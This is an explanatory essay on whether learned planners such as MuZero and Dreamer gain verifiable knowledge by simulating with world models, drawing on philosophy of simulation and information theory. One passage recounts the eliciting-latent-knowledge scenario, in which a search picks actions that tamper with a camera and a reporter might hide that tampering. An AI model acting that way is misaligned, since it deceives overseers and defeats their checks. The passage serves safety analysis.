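# Can AI planners gain verifiable new knowledge by simulating with learned models?

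## What a learned planner is, and what would count as new knowledge

Model-based reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from experience to predict how its environment responds to its actions, and uses those predictions to decide what to do. The environment can be a board game, a robot's workbench or a building. The agent receives a numerical reward at each step and aims to maximize the total over time. A learned planner is an agent that chooses actions by using its learned predictions to simulate possible futures and comparing them. The best-known example is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games without access to their rules.

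Such a planner can choose an action that its network did not favour before the predictions ran. The agent may have found something out this way, but its predictions add no new observations, the model may be wrong, and the result often exists only as numbers that no person can interpret. Whether the agent has gained knowledge that others can verify depends on how the planner works and how "knowledge" is defined.

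### The parts of a planner

A world model is a learned function that predicts how the environment changes when the agent acts. *Critiques of World Models* (Xing, Deng and colleagues, 2025) writes this as $s' \sim p(s' \mid s, a)$, where the model takes the current state $s$ and an action $a$ and returns a probability distribution over the next state $s'$.

Outside board games, an agent can seldom observe the full state of its environment. A camera image, for example, doesn't show what is behind a closed door. A network called an encoder therefore compresses the history of observations and actions into a latent state, a vector of numbers that the model uses to represent the situation, and the model predicts the next vector. These numbers have no fixed meaning in words. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of how such systems fail, warns against equating the latent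 state with the physical one. Two histories can be interchangeable for predicting reward but still differ in something that determines whether an action is safe.

A rollout, or internal simulation, is one run of the world model forward through a sequence of actions, with each predicted state used as input for the next prediction. The environment itself does not change during a rollout.

Two other learned components produce their outputs without a rollout. The policy prior weights the available actions, and the value function estimates the total future reward from a state, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ a little below 1 so that distant reward counts for less. Together they are the baseline for measuring what simulation adds.

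The planner is the procedure that generates rollouts, compares them and picks an action. In the general form that Xing and colleagues give, the score of a candidate sequence of $T$ actions is the expected value of

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k r_k + \gamma^T V(s_T),$$

which is the predicted reward along the way plus the value function's estimate of everything after the rollout stops. The planner wants the sequence with the highest score. With ten possible actions and twenty steps there are $10^{20}$ sequences, so real planners differ mostly in how they decide which few to try.

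### One decision by MuZero

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which plans with a tree search built from three functions: a representation function $h$ that encodes observations, a dynamics function $g$ that predicts the next latent state and reward, and a prediction function $f$ that gives the policy prior and value for any latent state.

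A decision begins with encoding. In an Atari game $h$ takes the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions and turns them into a latent state $s^0$, the root of the tree. From there the program runs a series of simulations. Each one walks down the existing tree, at every node taking the action that maximises

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the average value returned by earlier simulations through that action, $P$ is the policy prior, $N$ counts visits, and $c$ starts at 1.25 and grows very slowly. The second term is a bonus for actions with a high prior and few visits so far.

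When the walk reaches the edge of the tree, $g$ computes one new latent state and its reward, $f$ supplies a prior and a value for it, and the new state joins the tree. In the backup, the program adds the discounted rewards along the path to the value at the new leaf, uses the total to update the running average $Q$ of each action on the path, and raises each visit count by one. It runs this cycle 800 times per move in board games and 50 times in Atari. The program restricts the search to legal moves only at the root. Deeper in the tree, the search follows only the learned dynamics and can continue past the end of a game.

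Finally, MuZero draws an action with probability proportional to $N^{1/T}$, where $N$ is the action's visit count and the "temperature" $T$ sets how strongly the draw favors the most visited action.

An invented example shows how this can overturn the prior. Suppose the root has two moves, with priors of 0.9 and 0.1, and every simulation through the favoured move returns a value of 0.3 while every simulation through the other returns 0.8. (In a real search the values shift as the tree grows.) If ties go to the favoured move and an untried move counts as zero, the first 20 simulations all go through the favoured move. By then its bonus has shrunk and the other move's has grown, so simulation 21 tries the other move and returns 0.8. The search stays with that move through simulation 50, when the favoured move has 20 visits and the other has 30. After 800 simulations they have roughly 65 and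 735. At a temperature of 1, the 50-simulation counts give the other move a 60% chance of being chosen, compared with its prior of 10%. At 0.25, the setting late in Atari training, the chance is about 84%.

During training, MuZero unrolls its model for five steps along recorded play and adjusts all three functions together, so that predicted rewards match the observed ones, values match later returns, and the policy prior matches the search's visit counts. The latent state doesn't have to resemble the true state as long as the predicted rewards and values are right, a property called value equivalence. Because the prior is trained to match the search, what the search finds now tends to become an immediate preference later, so a claim that something is "new to the system" has to specify when.

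### Planners of other kinds

Dreamer runs its simulations during training rather than when making a decision. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which the world model starts from latent states of remembered experience and simulates the agent's own policy to a horizon of 16 steps. A value network scores these imagined futures, and the policy network shifts towards the actions that did better than expected. In the environment, the agent samples from that policy without lookahead. Its predecessor PlaNet instead searched over many action sequences at every decision (Hafner, *Introducing Dreamer*, 2020). The textbook-style overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls Dreamer's approach background planning. A later version obtained diamonds in Minecraft from recorded data alone, by practising inside the model (Hafner,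 Yan and Lillicrap, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). By the time such an agent acts, its simulations are over and their results are already in the policy prior. A single decision therefore can't show what the simulations contributed, and one has to compare the policy before and after the imagined training.

Model-predictive control comes from engineering, where chemical plants and oil refineries use it to compute control sequences under constraints. The learned version optimises a whole action sequence towards a goal. A typical optimiser rolls out a batch of random sequences, keeps those that end with the most reward or closest to a target state, generates variations on them, and repeats. The agent carries out the first action, observes what happened, and plans again. TD-MPC2, one of the systems in the survey by Wang and colleagues, does this in a latent space and adds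 a value estimate at the end of each rollout. The result can be checked because each plan is a definite sequence of actions that is predicted to reach the goal. Optimisers often find adversarial plans, which reach the goal in the model but fail in the world.

All of these are explicit planners, meaning that engineers built the world model as a separate component. An implicit planner has no such component. Its network learns by trial and error to map observations to actions, but appears to form and revise plans internally. *General agents need world models* (2025) cites growing evidence of this, and gives a proof that any agent that stays within a bounded margin of the best possible performance across a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model. In practice, it is hard to test whether an implicit planner gained new knowledge by simulating, because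 it has no search routine to switch off and no list of rollouts to inspect.

Researchers work instead with the network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it runs. They train a small model, called a probe, to read a chosen quantity from those activations. To test whether a maze-running agent represents the square it will reach in five moves, they would record its activations at many moments, note where the agent was five moves later, train the probe on most of these pairs and test it on the rest. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it, and a powerful enough probe can compute the answer itself from simpler information in the activations. Researchers therefore also use causal interventions, in which they change the activations, for instance so that the probe reads a different square, and check whether the agent's behaviour changes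 as predicted.

### Four tests, and three meanings of "beyond"

A planner outputs an action rather than a claim, so we need a rule for identifying its conclusion. The essay *Towards formalizing universality* collects several ways of ascribing beliefs to a computation. One is to assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer what it must believe about a line of play. Another is to ask how a computation's output would have differed if some fact had been different. For a program that runs a physical simulation, the essay considers ascribing belief in everything the simulated outcome implies. This quickly becomes excessive, since a program that simulated a room with two people in it atom by atom would be credited with extensive beliefs about those people. For planners, it is better to count as a conclusion only a claim about the environment that the planner's choice depends on, such as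 "this sequence of moves reaches the exit".

A conclusion of this kind counts as verifiable new knowledge if it passes four tests.

1. It is new. The system could not have produced it as an immediate output, or in words, before the rollouts ran.
2. It is true of the environment, and not merely of the model.
3. It is owed to the simulation. Take the rollouts away, leave everything else in place, and the conclusion goes too.
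4. Someone can check it without relying on the model that produced it.

The requirement that a conclusion come from the simulation is harder to meet than it may seem, because a search uses the value function at its leaves as well as the dynamics. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) point out in *What model does MuZero learn?* that when an agent does better with planning than without, part of the gain may come from the value network. The conclusion also needs an independent check. Running the planner again for longer does not provide one, because it mostly measures the model's consistency with itself.

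Novelty needs more care still, because "beyond what the system could state" has at least three meanings, and they are far apart.

The weakest sense of new knowledge is absence from the policy prior, which one can measure by comparing the prior with the visit counts. The two-move example easily meets this standard, as does a person who works out 17 × 24 on paper. This kind of novelty is real but unsurprising.

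Knowledge can also be called new if it is absent from any words the system can produce. MuZero has no language output, so all of its conclusions qualify, and the criterion distinguishes almost nothing for agents like it. The criterion is more useful when people want an explanation. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a hypothetical society that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics, and that trains a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions. The network predicts positions correctly many days ahead, but it outputs only forecasts, not a law of motion.

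In the most demanding sense, knowledge is new only if it is absent from everything an outsider can decode, by probes or any other means. The alignment literature has a similar concept, "inaccessible information", which *introduction to inaccessible information* describes as roughly whatever a model knows that an external agent cannot reliably learn. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the standard example, in which an AI guards a diamond. A learned predictor forecasts what the security camera will show after each candidate action sequence, and a search picks the sequence whose forecast looks best to people. Some sequences tamper with the camera. The predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere to forecast the resulting picture correctly, but its only output is the picture, in which the diamond looks safe. The natural remedy is a "reporter", a second output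 that draws on the same internal computation and answers questions about it, trained on cases simple enough for people to know the answer. Christiano and colleagues worry that a reporter could answer every such case correctly and still fail to report tampering that people cannot detect.

This last meaning is the strongest kind of novelty and the hardest to combine with an independent check. If nobody can decode a conclusion, researchers can't say what claim to check and can only test whether the action works. Calling a conclusion undecodable also means only that present tools can't decode it, so a better probe could overturn that judgment.

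### A route through a building

Suppose an agent has made three separate trips through a building, one between rooms A and B, one between B and C, and one between C and D. It has never gone from A to D. The agent is now in A, entering D gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Room A also has a door to a corridor that the agent has used many times, so the policy prior assigns the corridor a probability of 80%. The value function estimates A's value as near zero because no trip from A ever ended in reward.

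In the planner's rollouts, taking the corridor or going to B and back brings no reward. Going to B, then C, then D brings the reward on the third move, discounted to $0.9^2 = 0.81$, so the agent heads for B. The model can join the separate trips into this route only if the encoder assigns room B the same latent state whichever trip led there. If "B as seen from A" and "B on the way to C" map to unrelated vectors, the model can't connect the three trips.

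"D is three moves from A, by way of B and C" passes all four tests. The conclusion is new in the mild sense, because the prior favoured the corridor and the value function gave no guidance. Without the rollouts, the agent takes the corridor. The doors do connect, and a person can confirm the conclusion by walking the route or by laying the three trip records end to end. The agent has no language, so whether the conclusion can be put into words is uninteresting. It can almost certainly be decoded, because a probe that identifies the current room from the latent state should be easy to train.

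One error in the model can change the plan. The door from room B to D is locked, but the model represents it as open, perhaps because it was ajar on one of the agent's two trips to B. The same planner now finds a shorter route, A to B to D, worth 0.9. That is higher than 0.81, so the planner chooses the false route, and a longer search only adds more visits to it. Wang and colleagues describe the same failure in a robot whose internal state no longer includes an obstacle, so the model predicts a clear path and the planner takes it.

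The false conclusion is as new as the true one and also came from simulation. Its only failing is that it is false, and nothing inside the planner indicates this. Rerunning the search will not expose the error, and neither will a second model trained on the same trips if it learned the same mistake. The trip records are more helpful because they contain no passage from B to D, but a missing record shows only that the link lacks support, whereas trying the door shows whether the link exists.

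Judging the planner only by its actions can miss the error. Both routes begin with the move from A to B, so the first action is right even when the predicted route is wrong. An agent that replans at every step will reach B, fail at the locked door, correct its model, go round through C and arrive, and an observer who logs only arrivals will record a success. To catch the false belief before the agent reaches the door, the observer needs the predicted route, either as a readable sequence of actions or through a probe that decodes the rollout's latent states into rooms.

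## How simulation can yield knowledge without new observations

During a rollout, the agent receives no new observations. The starting latent state, the dynamics function and the value function are all set before the first simulated step, and together they determine what the search returns, apart from any random numbers it draws. This makes it puzzling how the result can be new to the system. Philosophers worked on the same puzzle in mental arithmetic and in thought experiments in physics long before anyone built a learned planner. Their answers mainly address two of the four tests, whether a conclusion can be new and whether it can be due to the simulation. They can only show where a conclusion's truth would have to come from.

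### Information that is present but out of reach

The psychologist Tania Lombrozo, in *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (2024), calls gaining knowledge without new observations "learning by thinking". In her opening example, the language model GPT-4 first answers that 420 is not 60% of 700. While explaining its answer, it calculates that 0.60 × 700 is 420 and reverses the answer without receiving any feedback.

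Lombrozo's explanation is that information can be present in a mind without being available to the process that needs it. The numerals 1998 and MCMXCVIII stand for the same number, but a procedure that tests whether a number is even by checking its last digit works only on 1998. Converting MCMXCVIII to 1998 adds no information about the number, but it allows the procedure to run. Lombrozo says such representations differ in their "accessibility conditions", and she uses the term representational extraction for creating a representation with new conditions.

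MuZero is a good example. Whatever its dynamics function has learned about the consequences of moves is stored in the network's weights. The step that picks an action can't use those weights directly, so the search converts what they encode into visit counts, which that step can use.

Lombrozo also argues that a thinking process can act as a premise that the thinker would not recognise. People who explain something to themselves tend to favour explanations with fewer root causes, meaning causes that are themselves unexplained. Her earlier chapter, *Learning by Thinking in Science and in Everyday Life*, describes an experiment on this with five-year-olds. The children saw two sick carrots from an illustrated garden. Both had grown in red soil, but one had also stood in the shade and the other near a broken sprinkler. Some children had to say why the plants were sick, and the rest only whether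 they were sick. Although all the children had seen the same carrots, those who had to explain were more likely to make later inferences that fitted the single cause, the soil. The preference for a common cause acted like a premise, although no child stated it.

A planner also has premises of this kind. Dreamer imagines futures only 16 steps long and uses a value network to estimate the rewards after that, which amounts to assuming that the network accounts for everything important beyond step 16. This assumption affects every conclusion, but the agent has no representation of it.

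It makes sense for a system to work out the consequences of its data on demand, rather than all of them when the data first arrive. Lombrozo argues that memory and time are limited, the implications of what a system holds are endless, and nobody knows in advance which of them will matter.

Lombrozo reviews work on language models that suggests one reason why a computed answer can be better than an immediate guess. If the training data contain clusters of related variables, a model may never have seen two distant variables together. A direct guess about how they relate is then more biased than a chain of short inferences through the variables between them. The agent in the building is in a similar position, because it has data on each door but none on the whole route. The advantage holds only if each short step is accurate.

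### Neither observation nor inference

*Learning Through Simulation* (Aronowitz and Lombrozo, 2020) uses a puzzle about water to illustrate a difficulty that simulation raises and ordinary reasoning does not. Two glasses have the same height and are filled to the same level, but one is wide and the other is narrow. If you tip them at the same rate, which spills first?

The wide cup starts to pour at a smaller tilt than the narrow one. In a 1999 experiment by Schwartz and Black, which Lombrozo's chapter recounts, only 18.8% of participants answered correctly when they had to judge outright. When they closed their eyes and tilted the cups until they imagined the water would begin to pour, all of them tilted the narrow one further. The feel of the cups may have helped, but people in a follow-up still did better than the explicit judgments when they only visualised the movement, without holding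 a cup or moving their hands.

We can also get the same answer with geometry. A half-full glass of height $h$ and width $w$ starts to spill when the water's surface runs from the lip to the opposite bottom corner, at a tilt $\theta$ with $\tan\theta = h/w$. This angle is 45 degrees for a glass as wide as it is tall, and about 72 degrees for one a third as wide as it is tall. Someone who reasons this way can point to the premises and explain why they support the conclusion, whereas someone who imagines tilting the glass usually can't, and may not even know whether the answer came from motor memory or a mental picture.

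Aronowitz and Lombrozo conclude that simulation is not a kind of inference, because a person who infers must in some sense take the premises to support the conclusion. They allow that a rat can do this without words if its behaviour tracks the link between evidence and conclusion, for instance by changing when the evidence stops applying. A person who simulates does not know which inputs or features of the process led to the output (the attribution question) or what justifies it (the warrant question).

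They also deny that simulation is a kind of inward observation. Suppose a golfer imagines a swing and "sees" the ball land a few inches to the right of the target. She has learned where the ball would land according to her current motor model. If that model has a bias to the left, only a real swing can reveal it. The same applies to a planner. A rollout is very good evidence about the model, but it is evidence about the environment only to the extent that the model is right.

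On their account, a single simulation can still teach something, but what it teaches is fragile, and repeated simulation can make it more robust. For example, the person pouring water can imagine the glasses nearly full, then nearly empty, and find that the answer stays the same. She then begins to learn what her model depends on, and can check those dependencies against real glasses.

MuZero's 800 simulations per move do not amount to such repetition, because the search varies the actions but keeps the starting state fixed. It therefore does not show which features of the position its evaluation depends on. A researcher could answer this attribution question by altering the input and rerunning the search. That would not settle the warrant question, since every rerun uses the same model.

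Simulation can also show that old observations support a theory. Aronowitz and Lombrozo take a case from the philosopher Eran Tal about the Bose-Hubbard model, a theory of particles in a lattice. An experiment in Munich in 2001 seemed to fit the theory, and one in Zurich in 2004 seemed not to. A third group then simulated what an experimenter would see if the theory were true, and the Zurich data matched what the theory predicted. The physicists already had the confirming evidence but didn't know it was confirming until the simulation ran. This is about the clearest example of gaining knowledge without new observations, although the existing observations still provided the confirmation.

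### Are thought experiments arguments?

Some philosophers would say that the opacity is superficial and that a good simulation is always an argument underneath. The dispute began with thought experiments, and its most famous case is Galileo's against the Aristotelian view that heavier bodies fall faster. If a light stone is tied to a heavy one, the light stone should slow the heavy one down, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair also weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should fall faster. The Aristotelian view implies both, so at least part of it must be false.

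John Norton, a philosopher of science, holds that this, like every thought experiment, is simply a picturesque argument. He claims that any thought experiment can be reconstructed as an argument that justifies its conclusion equally well, and that anyone who runs the thought experiment is in fact going through that argument. He has supported the first claim by reconstructing cases that critics offered as counterexamples. He also points out that some thought experiments support contradictory conclusions, and that the way to decide which to believe is to check which one rests on a sound argument.

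The physicist Ernst Mach thought instead that thought experiments draw on "instinctive knowledge", which people pick up through experience and never put into words. Tamar Gendler took this up in *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment* (1998), where she argues that reasoning about particular imagined objects can justify a conclusion that a straightforward argument from the same initial information could not. In the passage that Lombrozo's chapter quotes, she says argument cannot reach this knowledge "because the knowledge is not propositionally available". In Galileo's case, an Aristotelian could try to avoid Galileo's conclusion by denying that two stones tied together have any one definite speed. Picturing the stones makes that denial hard to believe, even though the stated premises never included the conviction that physical objects have such properties.

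Lombrozo agrees with Norton that some argument can always reach the thought experiment's conclusion. But she denies that the person could have reached it by explicit argument in the same circumstances, and the water-pouring figures support her on this point. She also denies that the value of the exercise lies entirely in the argument, because explaining or simulating can improve later learning even when its immediate conclusion is false. Camilleri (2014) takes a middle position, arguing that performing a thought experiment requires more than standard inference but that a logical argument takes shape along the way. Galileo's stones may also be a poor test case. El Skaf (2018), in *The function and limit of Galileo's falling bodies thought experiment*, argues that the whole debate ignores the history and misrepresents the example's purpose.

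For planners, the part of this that matters is whether the premises are there to be written down.

### A simulation written out as premises

With a conventional computer simulation they are, or nearly. Beisbart (2012), in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, extends Norton's view to these programs, although he has reservations about it for thought experiments. His example is a piece of gum that hangs from a ceiling by a thread while friction slows it and somebody keeps pushing it. If $\varphi$ is the angle of the thread, the equation of motion is

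$$\ddot\varphi = -\frac{g}{l}\sin\varphi - \frac{\gamma}{m}\dot\varphi + \frac{f_0}{ml}\cos(\omega t),$$

where the three terms stand for gravity, friction and the push. For some settings nobody can solve this with a formula, so a program moves forward in small time steps $\Delta t$. Write $V$ for the angular velocity and $f$ for the right-hand side of the equation. Beisbart reconstructs one run like this:

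1. At the start, the angle has the value $\varphi_0$.
2. At the start, the angular velocity has the value $V_0$.
3. At each later step, the angle equals the previous angle plus $\Delta t$ times the previous velocity.
4. At each later step, the velocity equals the previous velocity plus $\Delta t$ times the previous value of $f$.

Therefore the angles and velocities at all later steps have such and such values.

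For example, suppose there is no friction or push, $g/l$ is 10, $\Delta t$ is 0.1, and the gum starts at rest at 0.5 radians. After one step, the velocity is −0.48, but the angle is still 0.5 because the initial velocity was zero. After two steps, the angle is 0.45. We now have a new statement about the gum without having looked at it. It follows deductively from the four premises, so a person could have worked it out by hand.

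The computer rounds its numbers, so the printed values differ slightly from those the premises entail, and Beisbart weakens the conclusion to say that the angles are *approximately* the printed values. The third and fourth premises are also not literally true of any pendulum, since real motion doesn't proceed in jumps. A scientist who trusts the output is therefore also inferring the continuous motion from the stepwise rules.

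The run itself shows only that if the premises hold, so does the conclusion. To establish the conclusion, somebody must also show that the program reflects its target. This is called validation, and Beisbart leaves it outside his account. He thinks validation could usually be written as an argument too, but it would be a different argument that needs evidence from the target.

He rejects the idea that simulations get their power from being experiments, because an experimenter observes the system of interest, whereas someone who simulates a fluid observes a computer.

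### When nobody can write the premises down

Beisbart's general scheme has a premise for each initial value and another that the system evolves as if the algorithm were acting on those values. If a trained network such as MuZero's replaces the pendulum program, the premises would roughly be that the latent state at the root consists of certain numbers and that the game evolves as if the dynamics function were acting on those numbers. The conclusion would be that one move leads to a win more often than another.

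This has the form of an argument, but it lacks most of what made the pendulum version useful. Premises 3 and 4 above each made a claim about angles and velocities that a physicist could accept or dispute. The second premise about MuZero makes one claim about all the network's weights together, in effect that the network is right. Every variable in Beisbart's reconstruction also stands for a characteristic of the target, in units the scientist understands, whereas the numbers in a latent state have no such meaning. Beisbart says that a program that predicts with a black box "would probably not count as a computer simulation".

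The second half of the argument view, that running the simulation *is* going through the argument, is harder to apply to learned models. Beisbart defends it with the "extended mind" hypothesis, on which a scientist and her computer can form one thinking system. The computer's steps count as reasoning because she endorses the rules it follows. Nobody endorses the individual steps of a learned dynamics function, because nobody knows what they are. One could say that the engineers endorse the network as a whole, but then the reasoning has only one step, which is that the network predicts an outcome and is usually right.

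Mach and Gendler's picture fits the network better. Training stores information from experience in the weights that no one has put into propositions, and running the model draws on it. This explains how a rollout can return something useful, but not why anyone should believe it, since even people's instincts are sometimes wrong. Lombrozo describes a study in which some thought experiments elicited Newtonian intuitions about motion and others elicited mistaken "impetus" intuitions, often in the same person. Participants were less likely to endorse the mistaken intuitions afterwards. So simulation can help by exposing a conflict inside a model, but if the model is consistently wrong, there is no conflict to expose.

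This test weakens the accessibility account the least, because that account never required readable premises. It is also the least ambitious account, explaining only how a rollout's result can be new and why the agent needed the rollout to get it.

A simulation's output can also be treated as a report on existing evidence. The philosopher Wendy Parker, in *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation* (2020), argues that simulation results are higher-order evidence, meaning evidence that other evidence bearing on a hypothesis exists. Someone who lacks that other evidence can therefore learn something new about the world from the simulation. If this carries over to learned models, a rollout that predicts a clear path would be a sign that the agent's past experience supports that prediction. A person who never saw that experience could gain knowledge from the rollout, much as one does from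 an expert's verdict without seeing the expert's files. But this holds only if the model captured the experience properly. Physical theory and a history of forecasts help meteorologists judge this for a weather model, whereas a new network may come with neither.

### What computation cannot add

Information theory gives a precise version of the limit that keeps turning up here. Let $W$ stand for the facts about the world, $D$ for the data, $M$ for the trained model and $C$ for the conclusion of a rollout. They form a chain,

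$$W \to D \to M \to C,$$

in which each item depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. The mutual information $I(W;D)$ is the average number of bits by which learning $D$ reduces one's uncertainty about $W$. The data processing inequality states that this quantity can't grow along the chain:

$$I(W;C) \le I(W;M) \le I(W;D).$$

For the proof, we can split the information that $D$ and $M$ jointly carry about $W$ in two ways, as $I(W;D) + I(W;M\mid D)$ or as $I(W;M) + I(W;D\mid M)$. $I(W;M\mid D)$ is zero because the model depends on the world only through the data, and $I(W;D\mid M)$ can't be negative. So $I(W;M)$ is at most $I(W;D)$, and the same steps prove the other half.

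Information about the world can also come from the engineers, whose choices of architecture and training method can reflect what they know, for instance that an object stays the same object when it moves across an image. If $A$ stands for these built-in assumptions, the limit becomes $I(W;C) \le I(W;D,A)$. Random numbers drawn during the search don't raise this limit, because they are unrelated to the world.

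An invented example shows what the inequality rules out and what it allows. A lock has a four-digit code, and all 10,000 codes are equally likely, so identifying the code takes about 13.3 bits of information. A notice on the door says that the code is even, which supplies one bit and leaves about 12.3. However long an agent thinks about the notice, its best guess has only a 1 in 5,000 chance of being right.

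Suppose instead that the notice gives the code as the last four digits of $7^{77}$. This supplies all 13.3 bits. Working out that the digits are 9207 adds no information in Shannon's sense, because the notice already left no uncertainty. Yet a person who has read the notice still can't open the door until they do the calculation.

Planners face both cases. In the building from the previous section, the long route is like the power of 7 because the trip records already imply it. Whether the door between B and D is locked is like the even code.

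### Information for an observer with limited time

The standard theory awkwardly treats the person at the lock as having nothing left to learn. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Its main example is AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, which learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess and the training procedure both fit in a short program. The trained network therefore contains almost no information beyond that program by Shannon's measure, or by Kolmogorov's, which equates the information in an object with the length of the shortest program that prints it. Yet the network holds megabytes of weights, plays at a superhuman level, and took thousands of hours on specialised chips to train.

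Finzi and colleagues therefore define information relative to a time limit $T$. Take all programs $P$ that assign probabilities to the data $X$ within that limit, and find the one that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right].$$

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to specify the data once you have the program. At the minimum, the first term is the epiplexity, the structure that the bounded observer can find in the data, and the second is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to that observer.

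Under these definitions, computation can create information. The simplest example is a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast algorithm can distinguish from real randomness. Cryptographers believe such generators exist, but nobody has proved it. Finzi and colleagues prove that a generator turning $k$ bits into $n$ bits raises the time-bounded entropy by nearly $n - k$. If a 256-bit seed produces a million bits of output, an observer with limited time sees nearly a million bits of information, while one with unlimited time sees only 256. However, the time-limited observer can find no pattern in the output, so its epiplexity stays close to a constant and the added information is useless.

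Structure can also grow, which they test with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They ran three of the 256 possible rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Rule 15 produces a periodic pattern, which the network learned almost at once, but there was little to learn. The network made no progress on rule 30, so the output was effectively random to it. On rule 54 it improved slowly and continuously, and epiplexity was high. The three programs are about equally short and run for equally long, so the amount of computation doesn't determine whether the output contains anything learnable.

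Another of their experiments comes closer to planning. They trained models on a large collection of chess games in two formats. One gave the moves and then the final position, and the other reversed the order. The first is easy because the moves determine the position. The second requires the model to work back from a result to the actions that led there, and with enough computing power it yielded both higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. A planner faces something like the second problem, since it has a goal and needs the actions, while rolling a given sequence forward is like the first. The comparison is loose, because Finzi and colleagues measure what a network absorbs in training, not what a search finds when a planner decides. But it suggests why a planner can have a complete model and still have a lot to find out.

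Epiplexity doesn't measure whether simulated data match the real process. Finzi and colleagues say that it measures how much structure a model extracts and doesn't guarantee that the structure helps on any other task. If someone used rule 54 to model a real process that follows rule 30, the simulated data would have the same epiplexity as if the model were correct. AlphaZero avoids this problem because it searches with the actual rules of chess. Its simulated positions are real chess positions, and whatever follows from the rules is true of the game, although its judgments of who is winning can still be wrong. MuZero has to learn the rules from play. AlphaZero's success therefore shows that a bounded system can gain a great deal by computing, but it doesn't show how much of that gain remains when the system must also learn the model it computes with.

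### Is it enough to be right?

If a planner reaches a new, true conclusion through its rollouts, most philosophers would not call it knowledge on that basis alone, since a lucky guess can also be true. They disagree about what else knowledge requires.

According to reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, it is enough that the belief came from a process that usually produces true ones, even if the believer doesn't know that the process is reliable. Most people think about the perceptions of animals and small children this way, and it would let a network know things without understanding why they are true. Lombrozo relies on a modest version of this view. She says that nothing guarantees the results of thinking are true, but that evolution, experience or deliberate design has shaped the processes involved, so we can expect them to track the world at least partly and be "somewhat reliable".

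Laurence BonJour objected in 1980 with the example of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. One day this power leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour argues that the belief is irrational from Norman's own perspective, because he has no more reason to trust it than any other hunch. A person who acts on the output of an unexamined planner is in a similar position. In Aronowitz and Lombrozo's terms, she can't answer the warrant question.

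A reliabilist can reply that the demand for reasons is too strict, since hardly anybody can say why their eyesight is reliable. That seems fair for eyesight, but for planners the reliabilist has to say which process must be reliable. Suppose a planner considers 1,000 candidate plans, only one of which would work, and its model predicts correctly whether a plan will work 99% of the time. The model recognises the good plan but also wrongly approves about 10 of the 999 bad ones, and the planner picks at random among the approved plans. The chosen plan then works about once in 11 tries, so the planner's conclusions are only about 9% reliable even though the model's predictions are 99% reliable. Searching harder lowers the planner's reliability further if the extra candidates are mostly bad, because the model wrongly approves more of them.

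This is how an optimiser can end up with adversarial plans even when its model is good on average. So even by the reliabilist's standard, a high accuracy score for the world model doesn't by itself support the conclusions drawn from it. The relevant figure is the success rate of the plans the planner chose in conditions like the present ones.

The dispute matters less for knowledge that other people can verify. In Goldman's sense, the planner may know something without having reasons for it, even if nobody can recognise it as knowledge. But anyone who relies on the planner needs a reason to trust its conclusion, and a black box has no premises they can inspect. They can either check that conclusion directly or rely on a track record of earlier conclusions that somebody tested against the world.

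## Experiments that remove, replace or isolate planning

Researchers can test whether a conclusion depends on simulation by removing the simulation and seeing what the agent can still do, which is called an ablation. They turn off search when the agent acts, leave it out of training, or replace the learned model with the environment's true rules. But removing search usually changes other things too. An agent that searches during training visits different states, so it learns from different data. Learning a model may also give an agent better latent states, which can help it even if it never runs the model forward.

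Most of the detailed ablations are of MuZero and were published between 2019 and 2023, so their results describe agents from that period. Interpreting them requires knowing what MuZero's model is for, because the model can omit much of the world and still be useful for planning.

### What a value-equivalent model can leave out

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave value equivalence its formal definition. It rests on the Bellman operator, which is one step of lookahead written as a formula. Take a policy $\pi$, which gives the probability of each action in each state, and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state. Then

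$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\,\right],$$

where $A$ is an action drawn from $\pi$ and $S'$ is the state that follows. The real environment has one such operator for each policy, and so does any model of it. Two models are value equivalent, with respect to a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions, if their operators agree for every policy and every function in those sets.

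In this invented example, a corridor has three positions: start, middle and exit. The agent can step forward or wait. Reaching the exit gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. The corridor also has a lamp, which doesn't affect rewards or block the agent. The lamp never changes in the first world, but in the second, stepping onto the middle position switches it on.

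A model with three latent states, one for each position, predicts every reward correctly in both worlds. From the start, stepping forward twice has a value of 0.9, and waiting once first lowers this to 0.81, whatever the lamp does. Every rollout in this model is therefore identical in the two worlds, so the agent cannot learn which world it is in from rollouts, however many it runs.

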